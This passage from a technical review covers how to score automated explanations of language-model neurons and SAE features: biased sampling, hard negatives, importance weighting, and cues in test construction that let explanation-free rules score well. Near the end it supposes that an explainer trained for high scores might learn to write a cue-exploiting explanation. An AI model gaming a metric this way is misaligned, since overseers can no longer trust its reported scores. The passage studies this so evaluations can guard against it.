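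Correlation shows how much depends on the sample. For a rare unit with yes-or-no activations and predictions, the correlation over a large random sample is approximately

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

On a uniform sample, an explanation that fits twice as many inputs as it should gets a correlation of 0.71, and one that fits ten times as many gets 0.32. With top-and-random sampling, half of the test consists of top-activating inputs, on which the explanation is right. The other half is random, and the inputs on which the explanation is wrong are rare enough that they are usually absent from it, so the correlation stays near 1.

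For the same reason, replacing balanced accuracy with F1 doesn't fix a detection test. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1 because accuracy can mislead when features are inactive most of the time. That works if the test keeps the natural proportions of activating and non-activating excerpts. But in a test with 100 activating excerpts and 100 random ones, the explanation with a true precision of 10% would have a measured precision of about 100/100.09 and an F1 above 0.999.

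Oikarinen and colleagues note that correcting for the sampling can remove the bias. If the scorer accepts a share h of the activating excerpts and a share f of the non-activating ones, the precision on ordinary text is

precision = hγ / (hγ + f(1 − γ))

With only 100 random negatives, though, the estimate of f is too uncertain for this to help. For the same feature, active in 1 of 10,000 contexts, and a perfect scorer, the estimated precision is 100% if the test contains no false alarms and 1% if it contains one, so no test of this size can produce the true value of 10%.

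To be 95% confident that the precision is above one half, the scorer would have to classify about 30,000 random negatives without a false positive. Detection with Llama 70B would then cost about $1.80 per feature, 300 times as much as a test with 100 excerpts. Gao and colleagues had the same problem with simulation. They called precision extremely expensive to evaluate and measured it only for explanations written as word patterns, which a program can check without a language model.

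### How far the two tests apply to language models

Six of the eight groups of real units came from image models, and the other two came from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. For the GPT-2 models, Oikarinen and colleagues tested only the output neurons for the 500 most common tokens, using about 205,000 tokens of web text. Each of these neurons predicts one particular next token, so its correct explanation is known and the labels come directly from the text. They didn't test hidden neurons of language models, SAE features, or explanations and labels written by a language model.

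The failures should still carry over to SAE features, because they depend on how rarely a unit is active, not on the kind of unit. Many SAE features are rarer than common tokens, which makes balanced accuracy and AUROC even less sensitive. The evidence that a measure is good carries over less well. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure.

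The extra labels are also random, whereas a real broad explanation covers related things. To check whether this mattered, the researchers replaced the random labels with real broader categories for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The same measures failed, although balanced accuracy did better than before. It fell for 65% of units, compared with none when the labels were random.

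A further experiment with ImageNet shows when the choice of measure starts to matter. The researchers scored every pairing of a unit with an explanation and measured how well each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. With only the 1,000 ordinary classes, most measures were nearly perfect. Adding 400 broader classes, and units for them, separated the measures:

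| Measure | Ordinary classes only | With broader classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The biased measures are therefore good enough for distinguishing a correct explanation from an unrelated one, but they do badly when the alternatives include a broader version of the correct explanation.

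### Wording that leaves the prediction open

Measuring an explanation's precision requires knowing which texts it covers, but the wording is often ambiguous. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could mean that the neuron activates on all sentence-ending punctuation, most strongly on periods, or that it activates only on periods. If a question mark doesn't activate the neuron, the explanation is wrong under the first reading but correct under the second.

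The phrase "related to" is just as unclear, and more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain it. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover the ingredients of a pizza, all Italian food, or both.

The score depends on how the scorer interprets the explanation. Another explanation, "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai", could cover any place or only Shanghai. Suppose the unit is active only on Shanghai, and a quarter of random excerpts mention some place. A scorer that accepts only Shanghai gets a balanced accuracy close to 1, while one that accepts any place gets (1 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.88. The published detection prompt adds to the ambiguity because its football example, which also uses "specifically", is inconsistent.

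People have the same difficulty. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 24 AI experts descriptions of GPT-2 features and asked them to write phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that wouldn't. One participant took the description "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format" to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", which the feature needed.

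Their alternative is a small formal language. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, and a *field* matches anything in a category. The description of the time feature becomes [:field time:][:symbol p.m.:], and every participant who saw it included "p.m." in their phrases. Participants did as well or better with the formal descriptions on nine of the 12 features. A short description of the language and one example were enough preparation for participants, although Huang and colleagues had suggested that a formal language would require special training.

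Writing a description in a formal language makes its prediction clearer but doesn't make it correct. "The word *stop*" becomes [:symbol stop:], which is just as broad. The formal descriptions also scored about the same as ordinary-language ones on the usual tests, and Boggust and colleagues point out that slightly broad descriptions do well on detection and fuzzing. Formal descriptions can also still be ambiguous. For example, one feature was active on the names of famous musicians, but its description, [:field musician:], wrongly implies that "guitarist" would activate it.

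When explanations are written in ordinary language, it helps to ask the explainer to avoid "related to" and "specifically", and to state what the explanation excludes. For example, "the word *stop* after *don't* or *won't*, but not elsewhere" is easy to test.

### Are broad labels good enough for searching?

The bias towards recall can be defended on the grounds that most people use explanations to find features, and a broad label is good enough for that. EleutherAI suggests using cheap methods to map out the relevant features and then more expensive ones to study them in detail. Someone looking for features about stopping will find the "don't stop" feature even if it is labelled "the word *stop*". A label that is too narrow does more harm, because it can keep the feature out of the results altogether.

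A broad explanation is good enough for a first search, as long as the list of results stays short enough to check. That list can grow quickly when features share labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that in a set of 722 features with labels written by experts, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101. The experts' notes show that these features weren't interchangeable. Some were active in algebra or scientific writing, and others predicted words such as "are". A shared label can score highly on a detection test for all of these features, but the scores don't help anyone choose between them.

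The 82.1% probably overstates the problem for a typical SAE, because the set contains many features from the same few areas of grammar. Shared labels can also be useful, since someone sorting features into groups may want all 101 features under "plural nouns". McCann's proposed correction, which divides a detection score by the number of features with the same label, would penalise a correct label just for being common. For someone who needs one particular feature, it is more useful to check whether the description separates the intended property from its alternatives, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends.

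Broad labels cause problems when someone draws conclusions from a feature being inactive. When the feature labelled "the word *stop*" is active, the text almost certainly contains "stop", because the label's recall is high, but the text may also contain "stop" when the feature is inactive. Suppose a developer wants to detect threats in a model's input and picks a feature with the label "threats", a detection score of 0.99 and a precision of 10%. The feature will be inactive on nine out of ten threats.

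## Choosing test examples that expose broad and narrow explanations

To expose an explanation that is too narrow, a test must include the feature's weaker and less typical activations. Exposing one that is too broad requires texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature. Many tools have improved the activating examples but not the non-activating ones. For instance, Kim and colleagues take five activating examples from each of four bands of activation strength, but their scores still use random non-activating texts.

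### Activating examples

The choice of activating examples comes up twice: when the explainer reads them and when the scorer is tested on them. Paulo and colleagues varied what the explainer read and kept their usual 200-excerpt test, which has ten activating excerpts from each decile. (A decile is a tenth of the activating excerpts, sorted by strength.) These are the median scores:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
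|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random, from all activating excerpts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Even numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Explanations based on the strongest examples are concise and specific. They are better at identifying text that doesn't activate the feature, but their accuracy falls faster as activations weaken. Explanations based on all activation deciles cover more of the feature's activity but are sometimes too broad. Their lead in detection is only 0.02, and it might shrink or reverse with harder negatives, because being too broad hardly lowers an explanation's score on random ones.

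Sampling evenly across deciles gives similar results to random sampling because a random sample already has about a tenth of its excerpts in each decile. Even sampling matters more when the sample is small, since ten random excerpts have a 35% chance of including none from the top decile, compared with 1.5% for 40. Some tools instead divide the range of activation values into ten equal steps. Most excerpts then fall into the lowest steps, so taking equal numbers from each step over-represents strong activations.

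Testing only on the strongest excerpts hides the difference between narrow and wide coverage. Suppose a narrow explanation fits every excerpt in the top two deciles and half of those in the other eight, while a wider one fits 95% in every decile. Neither produces false positives. In the top two deciles, the narrow explanation has a recall of 1 and the wider one 0.95. Across all deciles, the narrow explanation's recall falls to 0.60, while the wider one's stays at 0.95.

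It is unclear whether an explanation should have to cover weak activations. EleutherAI suggests that they tend to be less related to what the feature represents, especially in smaller SAEs. But Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from the top ones and hard to predict from them. They studied image models, but their results are a good reason to report recall separately for strong and weak activations.

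Sampling across deciles doesn't test whether an explanation ranks activation strengths correctly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* checked this with 80 synthetic features, each with a correct explanation and one that swapped its high and middle activations. Yes-or-no and fuzzing-style scoring rated the correct explanation higher for at most 22 features, because both explanations predict the same active texts. A score that used activation strengths in coarse steps rated it higher for 67, and the study's own strength-based score did so for all 80.

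### Silent texts that resemble the activating ones

In their 2025 work on revising explanations, Ma and colleagues look for non-activating sentences that are similar to the activating ones, rather than using random non-activating texts. They report that these similar sentences are more effective at proving explanations wrong and expose biases in existing explanation methods.

One way to build such a set is to embed all the sentences and keep the non-activating ones whose vectors are nearest to those of activating sentences. But embeddings mostly capture meaning. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the nearest non-activating sentences may be about refusing to give up. They would test the explanation "encouragement to continue" but not "the word *stop*".

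A plain text search can fill this gap by finding excerpts that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. However, it only finds words someone thought to search for, and it doesn't help with features that respond to a topic or tone.

The search terms used to find negatives also affect which scores are comparable. Every explanation of a feature gets the same negatives if the search looks for texts similar to the activating ones, but different negatives if it uses each explanation's wording. To make scores comparable in the second case, researchers can pool the negatives found for all the candidate explanations and test each candidate on the whole pool.

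### Texts that activate a neighbouring feature

SAEs often contain several features for closely related things, and larger SAEs tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones. One can get hard negatives by finding the features whose directions are most similar to the target feature's and collecting texts on which they are active but the target feature isn't.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared such negatives with random ones, using 100 randomly chosen features from an SAE for each of eight subject models. With Qwen as explainer and Mistral as scorer, the average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.68:

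| Subject model | Random negatives | Neighbour negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

The explanations for Gemma 2 9B look clearly better than those for GPT-2 with random negatives, but the difference disappears with neighbours. This doesn't prove that the explanations are equally precise, because each SAE has its own neighbours and some are closer than others. Scores may also drop with neighbours either because the explanations are too broad or because the scorer is bad at fine distinctions.

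Taking negatives from neighbours with a similar direction doesn't always make the test harder. When Mistral explained the features whose removal did the most damage to Qwen 2.5 7B, AUROC was 0.586 with random negatives and 0.625 with negatives from neighbours.

Taking negative examples from neighbouring features can also produce wrong labels, because neighbours are often active on the same text. Suppose "please don't stop" activates both the target feature, "don't stop", and a neighbour for commands not to do something. If the test labels every text that activates the neighbour as a negative, a correct explanation loses points for accepting "please don't stop". If 30 of 100 such negatives also activate the target, a perfect explanation gets a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.70) / 2, or 0.85. EleutherAI tried taking negatives from neighbours in 2024 but left the results in an appendix because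 it hadn't fully accounted for features that are active together.

The remedy is to check the target feature's own activation and discard any text where it is above zero. This still leaves some doubtful cases with a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. A feature's activation can be zero because other features were stronger, even though the text contains what it responds to. The feature's value before the cut-off identifies these near misses, and it is reasonable to leave them out of the main test.

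### Texts written to fit the explanation

Sometimes no natural text can expose an explanation that is too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, the explainer will probably leave out the condition, and no excerpt will contradict its explanation. The same study compared descriptions with search patterns that defined the correct answer. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

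A language model can write texts that fit an explanation, as in Huang and colleagues' audit, and the share that activate the feature estimates the explanation's precision. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature whose original explanation was "third-person singular verbs". Texts written from that explanation did not activate the feature, because it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

This estimate can be too high if the model writes only typical examples, or too low if its short, tidy sentences lack context that the feature depends on. A person or a second model should check that the texts fit the explanation before anyone counts a lack of activation as a failure.

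Near misses are harder to generate, because language models don't reliably write texts that almost contain a concept. EleutherAI suggests editing activating texts instead. One edit replaces the active word with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, and another keeps the active word and replaces the words around it. Changing "don't stop" to "please stop" would show that the negation matters.

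In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to look for two kinds of counterexample to an explanation. The model writes texts that lack the property the explanation describes but still activate the feature, which shows that the explanation leaves something out. It also paraphrases activating texts so that they keep the property but no longer activate the feature, which shows that the explanation is too broad or describes the wrong thing.

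### Using counterexamples to revise an explanation

Close negatives can improve an explanation as well as test it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi's 2025 method divides each explanation into structured components so that it can cover a feature with several meanings. It then repeatedly refines the explanation using a tree search, in which one version can branch into several revisions. They report that both the structured format and the tree search improved explanation quality. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent also tests and refines several candidate explanations over multiple rounds.

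Text used to revise an explanation should stay out of the final test. Suppose ten explanations all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and each is scored on 50 excerpts. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.89 on average, by luck.

### Weighting an uneven sample

A test with many strong activations and close negatives doesn't have the same mix as ordinary text. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to the texts that the test over-represents. Write p(x) for the probability of drawing text x from ordinary text, q(x) for its probability under the test's sampling rule, and h(x) for the quantity to average. With n sampled texts, the estimate is

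average of h ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

A text that is ten times as likely to appear in the test as in an ordinary sample gets a weight of one tenth. The selection rule must give every text that matters some chance of being chosen.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used this method for neurons in image models. Human raters judged whether an image contained the concept in the explanation, and the goal was to estimate how well those judgments correlated with the neuron's activations over the whole image collection. Having three people rate every image would have cost about $600 per explanation. A small random sample was cheaper but often contained no image with the concept.

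The correlation is the average of h(x) over all images, where h(x) is the image's activation multiplied by its concept label, after subtracting the mean of each and dividing by its standard deviation. The most efficient rule samples images in proportion to the absolute value of h(x). The labels aren't known in advance, so the researchers used predictions from SigLIP, an image-and-caption model, in their place. They added a small constant so that every image could be selected, and used the same importance weights to correct the labels' mean and standard deviation.

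They first reported that this needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for similar accuracy. The code for the later version of the paper, *Beyond Top Activations*, gives a figure of about 15 times fewer. Sampling by squared activation alone was less efficient but still beat uniform sampling. It needed no guess about the labels, so it is easy to adapt to text, where the activations are already recorded.

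The simplest version for text divides the excerpts into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose a collection has a million excerpts, and the explanation under test is "the word *stop*":

| Group | Excerpts in collection | Sampled | Weight of each | Accepted by scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong activations | 100 | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| Weaker activations | 900 | 50 | 18 | 40 |
| Silent, with "stop" | 9,000 | 50 | 180 | 45 |
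| Other silent excerpts | 990,000 | 50 | 19,800 | 0 |

Each sampled excerpt's weight is the number of excerpts it represents in the collection. The accepted activating excerpts represent 50 × 2 + 40 × 18 = 820 of the collection's 1,000 activating excerpts, so recall is 0.82. The false alarms represent 45 × 180 = 8,100 excerpts, so precision is 820 / (820 + 8,100), or 0.09. Without weights, recall would be 0.90 and precision 0.67.

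The recall estimate is fairly stable, but a single error can still change the precision estimate sharply, as it can with small random samples. One false alarm in the last group would cut precision to 0.03.

False alarms were also a problem in the image study. Raters erred about 13% of the time, so for a concept that appears in one of every 1,000 images, they would give about 130 false alarms for each image that contains it. The researchers therefore combined ratings using Bayes' rule. If 1% of images contain the concept, an image with two "yes" votes out of three has only a 6% chance of containing it, but a majority vote would count the concept as present. Repeated answers from one language model are less useful because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

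### A recommended test set

A test of 200 natural excerpts and 40 written texts is a reasonable starting point for a feature with enough activating excerpts, though the exact split is a matter of judgment.

| Part of the test | Number | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Activating, ten from each decile | 100 | Recall, overall and by strength |
| Silent, random | 40 | False-alarm rate |
| Silent, with the same words | 20 | False-alarm rate |
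| Silent, with similar meaning | 20 | False-alarm rate |
| Silent, with a neighbouring feature active | 20 | False-alarm rate |
| Written to fit the explanation | 40 | Precision on written texts |

The 60 close negatives are enough to spot a serious problem with one feature. If the true false-alarm rate is 30%, the estimate will usually be within 12 percentage points of it. With only 20 excerpts of each kind, the margin is about 20 points, so comparisons between the three kinds are more useful as averages over many features. Neurons don't have SAE neighbours, so their test can use more of the other two kinds.

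The explainer and the test should use texts from different documents, because two excerpts from one article can share names, phrases and topics. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used separate sets of articles of about 500,000 tokens each. All natural excerpts should be cut and marked in the same way, so that the scorer can't use differences in format like those Chen found in stored tests.

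Evaluations should report precision and recall separately, and weight precision by group size if the sizes are known. Suppose one explanation accepts 95 of 100 activating excerpts and 36 of 100 silent ones, while another accepts 61 of the activating excerpts and 2 of the silent ones. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.795, but the first is too broad and the second is too narrow.

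## Checking that the scorer needs the explanation

A scorer should do well on a test only if it has a good explanation. But it can do well without one if the way a program builds the test items reveals the answers. For example, if every activating excerpt were longer than every silent one, a rule that only counts tokens would get a perfect score.

Researchers had already met this problem in natural language inference, where a model predicts whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone, and it still did well. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues to the answer, such as adding "not" to make a contradiction. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018),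 Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues argued that such a test should depend on both sentences, and used a model given only one of them as a baseline.

In October 2026, Chen applied the idea to automated interpretability. An explanation-free rule answers each test item from its construction (the positions of the tokens, which tokens are marked, and which excerpt they belong to), without using the explanation or the words of the text. Chen examined test items from Neuronpedia, Delphi, SAEBench and OpenAI's 2023 release, and found cues that such a rule can use in all but SAEBench's.

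### Excerpts cropped around the peak

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing runs for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Each activating excerpt is a 17-token window cut around the feature's strongest activation. In a random sample of 500 features, 91.3% of activating excerpts had their peak on the ninth token, the middle of the window.

In fuzzing, the marks on these activating excerpts nearly always include the centre token (the ninth), and the marks on negatives almost never do. The rule "yes if the centre token is marked", which doesn't use the explanation, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that scored the same items with the explanations averaged 0.838 over 1,001 runs (0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B).

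Cropping affects simulation scores too. Suppose a test has 25 excerpts of 17 tokens, and the feature has the same activation on the centre token of 20 excerpts and is inactive everywhere else. Predicting 1 on every centre token and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.89. Real features vary in strength and are often active on several tokens, but the same prediction still gave an average correlation of 0.732 across the 500 features.

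Some other pipelines lack this cue. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token excerpts in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. SAEBench crops its excerpts around the peak, but its detection test shows them without marks, so a rule about marks can't be applied.

### Marks that differ between positives and negatives

Neuronpedia describes its fuzzing score as marking random tokens in negatives, in the same proportion as in activating excerpts, but the code that Chen traced marks more tokens in negatives. In an activating excerpt, the code marks only tokens with at least 30% of the excerpt's highest activation. In a negative, it marks as many tokens as the feature's activating excerpts have active tokens on average, including weakly active ones. Negatives had 3.6 marks against 1.9 for activating excerpts in the GPT-2 runs, and 19.9 against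 9.2 in the Gemma runs.

All of a feature's negatives also have the same number of marks. A rule that answers "yes" unless the excerpt has that many marks scored 0.969 on the GPT-2 runs.

The positions of the marks are another cue, because the program resets its random number generator before marking the negatives and so marks the same places every time. Delphi's current version always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a negative, plus at least one other. Only 4.3% of activating excerpts have a mark on the 25th token. The rule "yes unless the 25th token is marked" therefore accepts 95.7% of activating excerpts and rejects every negative, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.98.

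Delphi centres excerpts when its `center_examples` setting is off, the opposite of what the name suggests. Centring puts the peaks on the 25th token as well, so the rule about that token drops to chance, but a rule about the last token then works even better.

| Test items | Explanation-free rule | Rule's score | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Yes if the centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
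| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default setting | Yes unless the 25th token is marked | 0.978 | – |
| Delphi, default setting | Number of marks | 0.944 | – |
| Delphi, centred excerpts | Yes unless the last token is marked | 0.994 | – |
| Delphi, centred excerpts | Number of marks | 0.935 | – |

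Chen chose the last-token rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat optimistic.

There is a limit to what any rule of this kind can score. Let P₊(m) be the probability that an activating excerpt has the pattern of marks m, and P₋(m) the probability that a negative has it. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are:

TV = ½ Σ |P₊(m) − P₋(m)|

A rule that uses only the marks then satisfies

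balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

Suppose half of the activating excerpts have one mark, 30% have two and 20% have four, while every negative has four. The distance between the two distributions is ½ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.8, so a rule that uses only the number of marks can score at most 0.9. The rule "yes unless there are four marks" reaches this limit because it accepts 80% of the activating excerpts and rejects all the negatives. If the two distributions were identical, the distance would be 0 and every rule based on marks would score exactly 0.5.

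A scorer can still tell correct excerpts from incorrect ones by counting marks if only the average number of marks is matched, as in EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing. For example, if half of the correct excerpts have one mark and half have three, while every incorrect one has two, the averages match but counting marks is enough to classify every excerpt correctly.

### Top excerpts listed first

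In the released files of OpenAI's top-and-random tests, a neuron's five strongest excerpts always come first. Chen predicted 1 on every token of the first five excerpts and 0 on every token of the rest. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, these predictions scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, and they scored higher than GPT-4's on 287 of them.

Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 can't have used the rule because it didn't have access to the order of the excerpts. The comparison shows how much of a simulation score comes from knowing which excerpts are strong, without knowing anything about their tokens.

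### Splitting a simulation score into two parts

The pooled correlation can be split exactly into a within-sequence part and a between-sequence part, where a sequence is one excerpt. The within-sequence part reflects how well the simulator finds the right tokens in each excerpt, and the between-sequence part how well it predicts which excerpts have more activity overall:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

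Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's average from its true and predicted activations, and r_b is the length-weighted correlation between the excerpts' true and predicted averages. The term η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

For example, suppose the true activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 in excerpt A and 0 throughout excerpt B. Here are three possible sets of predictions:

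| Predictions for A | Predictions for B | Within | Between | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0, 8, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

In the second row, r_w is 0.61, η is 0.33, η̂ is 0.50 and r_b is 1. The within-sequence part is 0.61 × 0.94 × 0.87 = 0.50, and the between-sequence part is 1 × 0.33 × 0.50 = 0.17. The third row has the same score for a different reason. Its simulator finds the right token in A but can't tell the two excerpts apart.

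Predictions that are constant within each excerpt, as in the first row, can score at most η, which they reach if they equal the excerpts' true averages. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, η averages 0.288, so predicting each excerpt's true average would score higher than GPT-4's simulator (0.160) and Jev (0.197). This rule can't be used in practice because it requires the true activations, but it shows how high a score is possible without identifying which tokens in an excerpt activate the neuron.

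Of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4, 0.027 is between sequences and only 0.010 is within them, so Jev is mainly better at predicting which excerpts matter.

That ability has some value, because a good explanation should help a simulator recognise the relevant texts. But on a top-and-random test, the simulator mostly has to tell a unit's strongest excerpts from random text, and a broad explanation makes that just as easy. Reporting r_w next to the pooled score shows whether the simulator can also find the right tokens.

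### Did the scorers use the cues?

A rule can exploit a cue that the language models do not use. Chen checked whether three scorers used the centre cue by looking at the few items in the stored runs of 50 features where it points to the wrong answer. Eleven activating excerpts had no mark on the centre token, so a scorer that followed the cue would have rejected them. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the eleven, compared with 69% to 79% of the other activating excerpts. All three also rejected all five negatives with a marked centre token. Sixteen items per scorer is a small sample, but it showed no sign that the scorers used this cue.

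The evidence on the number of marks is less clear. The scorers did better on features where the counting rule also did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The scorers may have used the count, or features that are active on only a few tokens may be easier for both.

Extra marks can make the test easier even if the scorer follows its instructions and never compares counts, because every marked token has to fit the explanation. If a random token has a 20% chance of fitting a broad explanation, a negative with two marks passes 4% of the time and one with four marks passes 0.16%.

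The comparison with the centre rule is also uncertain, because Neuronpedia's stored runs don't record which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the code and had to infer which version of it was used. If the negatives' marks were instead at random positions, the centre rule would average 0.880, still above 0.838, but it would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which isn't a clear win. The counting rule's 0.969 is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on the positions.

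The results also come from few sources. Only one SAE had many stored runs, the Gemma results cover 12 features, and Chen built the Delphi items locally.

### Do the cues change which features score best?

If a cue raised every score by the same amount, comparisons between features would still be valid. To test whether it did, Chen had Jev simulate 49 features on the stored, centred excerpts and again on excerpts cut at random points from ordinary text.

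The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The cue may not explain the whole drop, because the new excerpts were also longer (64 tokens instead of 17) and included a larger share of random text.

The order of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of scores. The scores on the stored excerpts had a weaker rank correlation, 0.51, with the scores from always predicting the centre token. By the criterion Chen had fixed in advance, these results did not show that the cue reordered the features.

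This doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Chen applied the same criterion to artificial scores that mixed the cue with the scores from ordinary text. The criterion detected a problem in every run only when the cue had a weight of at least 0.7. A second test, which compared several explanations of each feature, was also inconclusive. The best-scoring explanation differed between the two kinds of excerpt for 29% of features, but it differed about as often between two halves of the same set.

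Rankings of features within one SAE may therefore be reasonably safe. It is riskier to compare average scores from pipelines that crop or mark excerpts differently, although Chen didn't test whether such comparisons go wrong.

### A procedure for checking a test

Five steps would remove the known cues or show how much they matter:

1. Keep the explainer's examples out of the test. Delphi's documentation describes a sampler that separates the two, but Chen found that the code draws both with the same random seed. As a result, the explainer had already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test examples. If an explanation fits everything the explainer read but only 75% of other activating excerpts, this overlap raises its recall from 0.75 to 0.80.
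2. Cut the excerpts so that the peak is equally likely to be at any position, and plot the positions before scoring anything. Chen threw away a first batch because too many peaks were near the two ends.
3. Copy the negatives' marks from activating excerpts of the same feature and length. If each activating excerpt passes its marks to exactly one negative, every rule based only on marks scores 0.5. Chen derived this method but hasn't built a test with it.
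4. Score a few explanation-free rules on the same items and report the best one next to the scorer's result. Choose the rules in advance: one fixed position, the centre token, and the number of marks are a reasonable start. For simulation, add the order of the excerpts and report r_w.
5. Run the test again with the explanations shuffled between units.

Joining several cropped excerpts into one longer passage does not replace step 2. When Chen joined four excerpts per passage, the peaks moved to the centre of each excerpt. Predicting activity at those centres scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476.

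New excerpts need new activations, and computing these for GPT-2 small requires putting the beginning-of-sequence token before the text. The model's internal vector for the first token of its input is unusually large. Without the extra token, the first real word comes first in the input and accounts for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation. On the stored excerpts, the median correlation between Chen's activations and Neuronpedia's was 0.082 without the token and 0.978 with it.

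Step 3 removes cues in the marks but not in the marked text. Suppose a feature is always active on whole nouns. Marks copied from its activating excerpts may land on commas and word endings in the negatives, so a scorer could guess which items are negatives without the explanation. To check for this, one can train a classifier on the marked excerpts alone, as in the work on language inference.

### Shuffled explanations

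Shuffling is the most direct check because it gives each unit another unit's explanation while keeping the scorer and the items the same. Shuffling the list of units and giving each one the next unit's explanation ensures that none keeps its own.

Huang and colleagues used this check before Chen's study. They paired explanations with random neurons and, in a harder comparison, with neurons whose own explanations were similar in meaning. The harder comparison is useful for SAEs in which many features share a label, because a random swap may then assign a correct explanation by chance.

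Paulo and colleagues found that random explanations lowered the median simulation score from 0.29 to −0.02 and the median fuzzing and detection scores to 0.51. The fuzzing result is further evidence that scorers don't rely on the marks alone, because a scorer that did would have scored well above 0.5 even with random explanations.

A quarter of the random explanations scored 0.57 or more on fuzzing, so a score of 0.57 for a single feature is no evidence that its explanation is right. Averages are much steadier. Given the spread of these scores, the mean over 100 features is accurate to within about 0.02.

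The control is also cheap, costing about $6 for 1,000 features at Paulo and colleagues' prices for detection with Llama 70B. Delphi includes a function that loads random explanations.

For a trained scorer, a blank explanation is an inadequate control, and a copy trained without explanations is a better one. Chen's small text encoder kept only 12% of its score when given a blank explanation, but a copy trained without explanations scored close to the original. The original's drop was therefore probably due to the unfamiliar blank input rather than a need for the explanation.

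Dropping to chance with shuffled explanations is only a minimum requirement for a score. An overly broad explanation such as "the word *stop*" will easily beat a shuffled one, so the test still needs harder negatives to check precision.

### Must a scorer beat the best rule?

Chen proposes that a score count as evidence about an explanation only if it passes both controls. The score must be higher than the best explanation-free rule's score on the same items, and shuffling must bring it down to that rule's level or below.

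The first condition seems too strict for a scorer that cannot exploit the cue. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev scored 0.197, which is below the 0.227 that a rule can reach from the order of the excerpts without any explanation. With shuffled explanations, Jev's score fell to 0.017, so nearly all of the 0.197 depended on having the right explanation.

The comparison with a rule matters more when someone trains or tunes a scorer or an explainer on the test items, because the model can then learn a cue that a prompted model would overlook. On Neuronpedia's centred excerpts, the explanation "the token in the middle of the excerpt" could score close to 0.979 with a scorer that counts tokens reliably, and an explainer rewarded for high scores might learn to write it.

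### Scores on excerpts without the position cue

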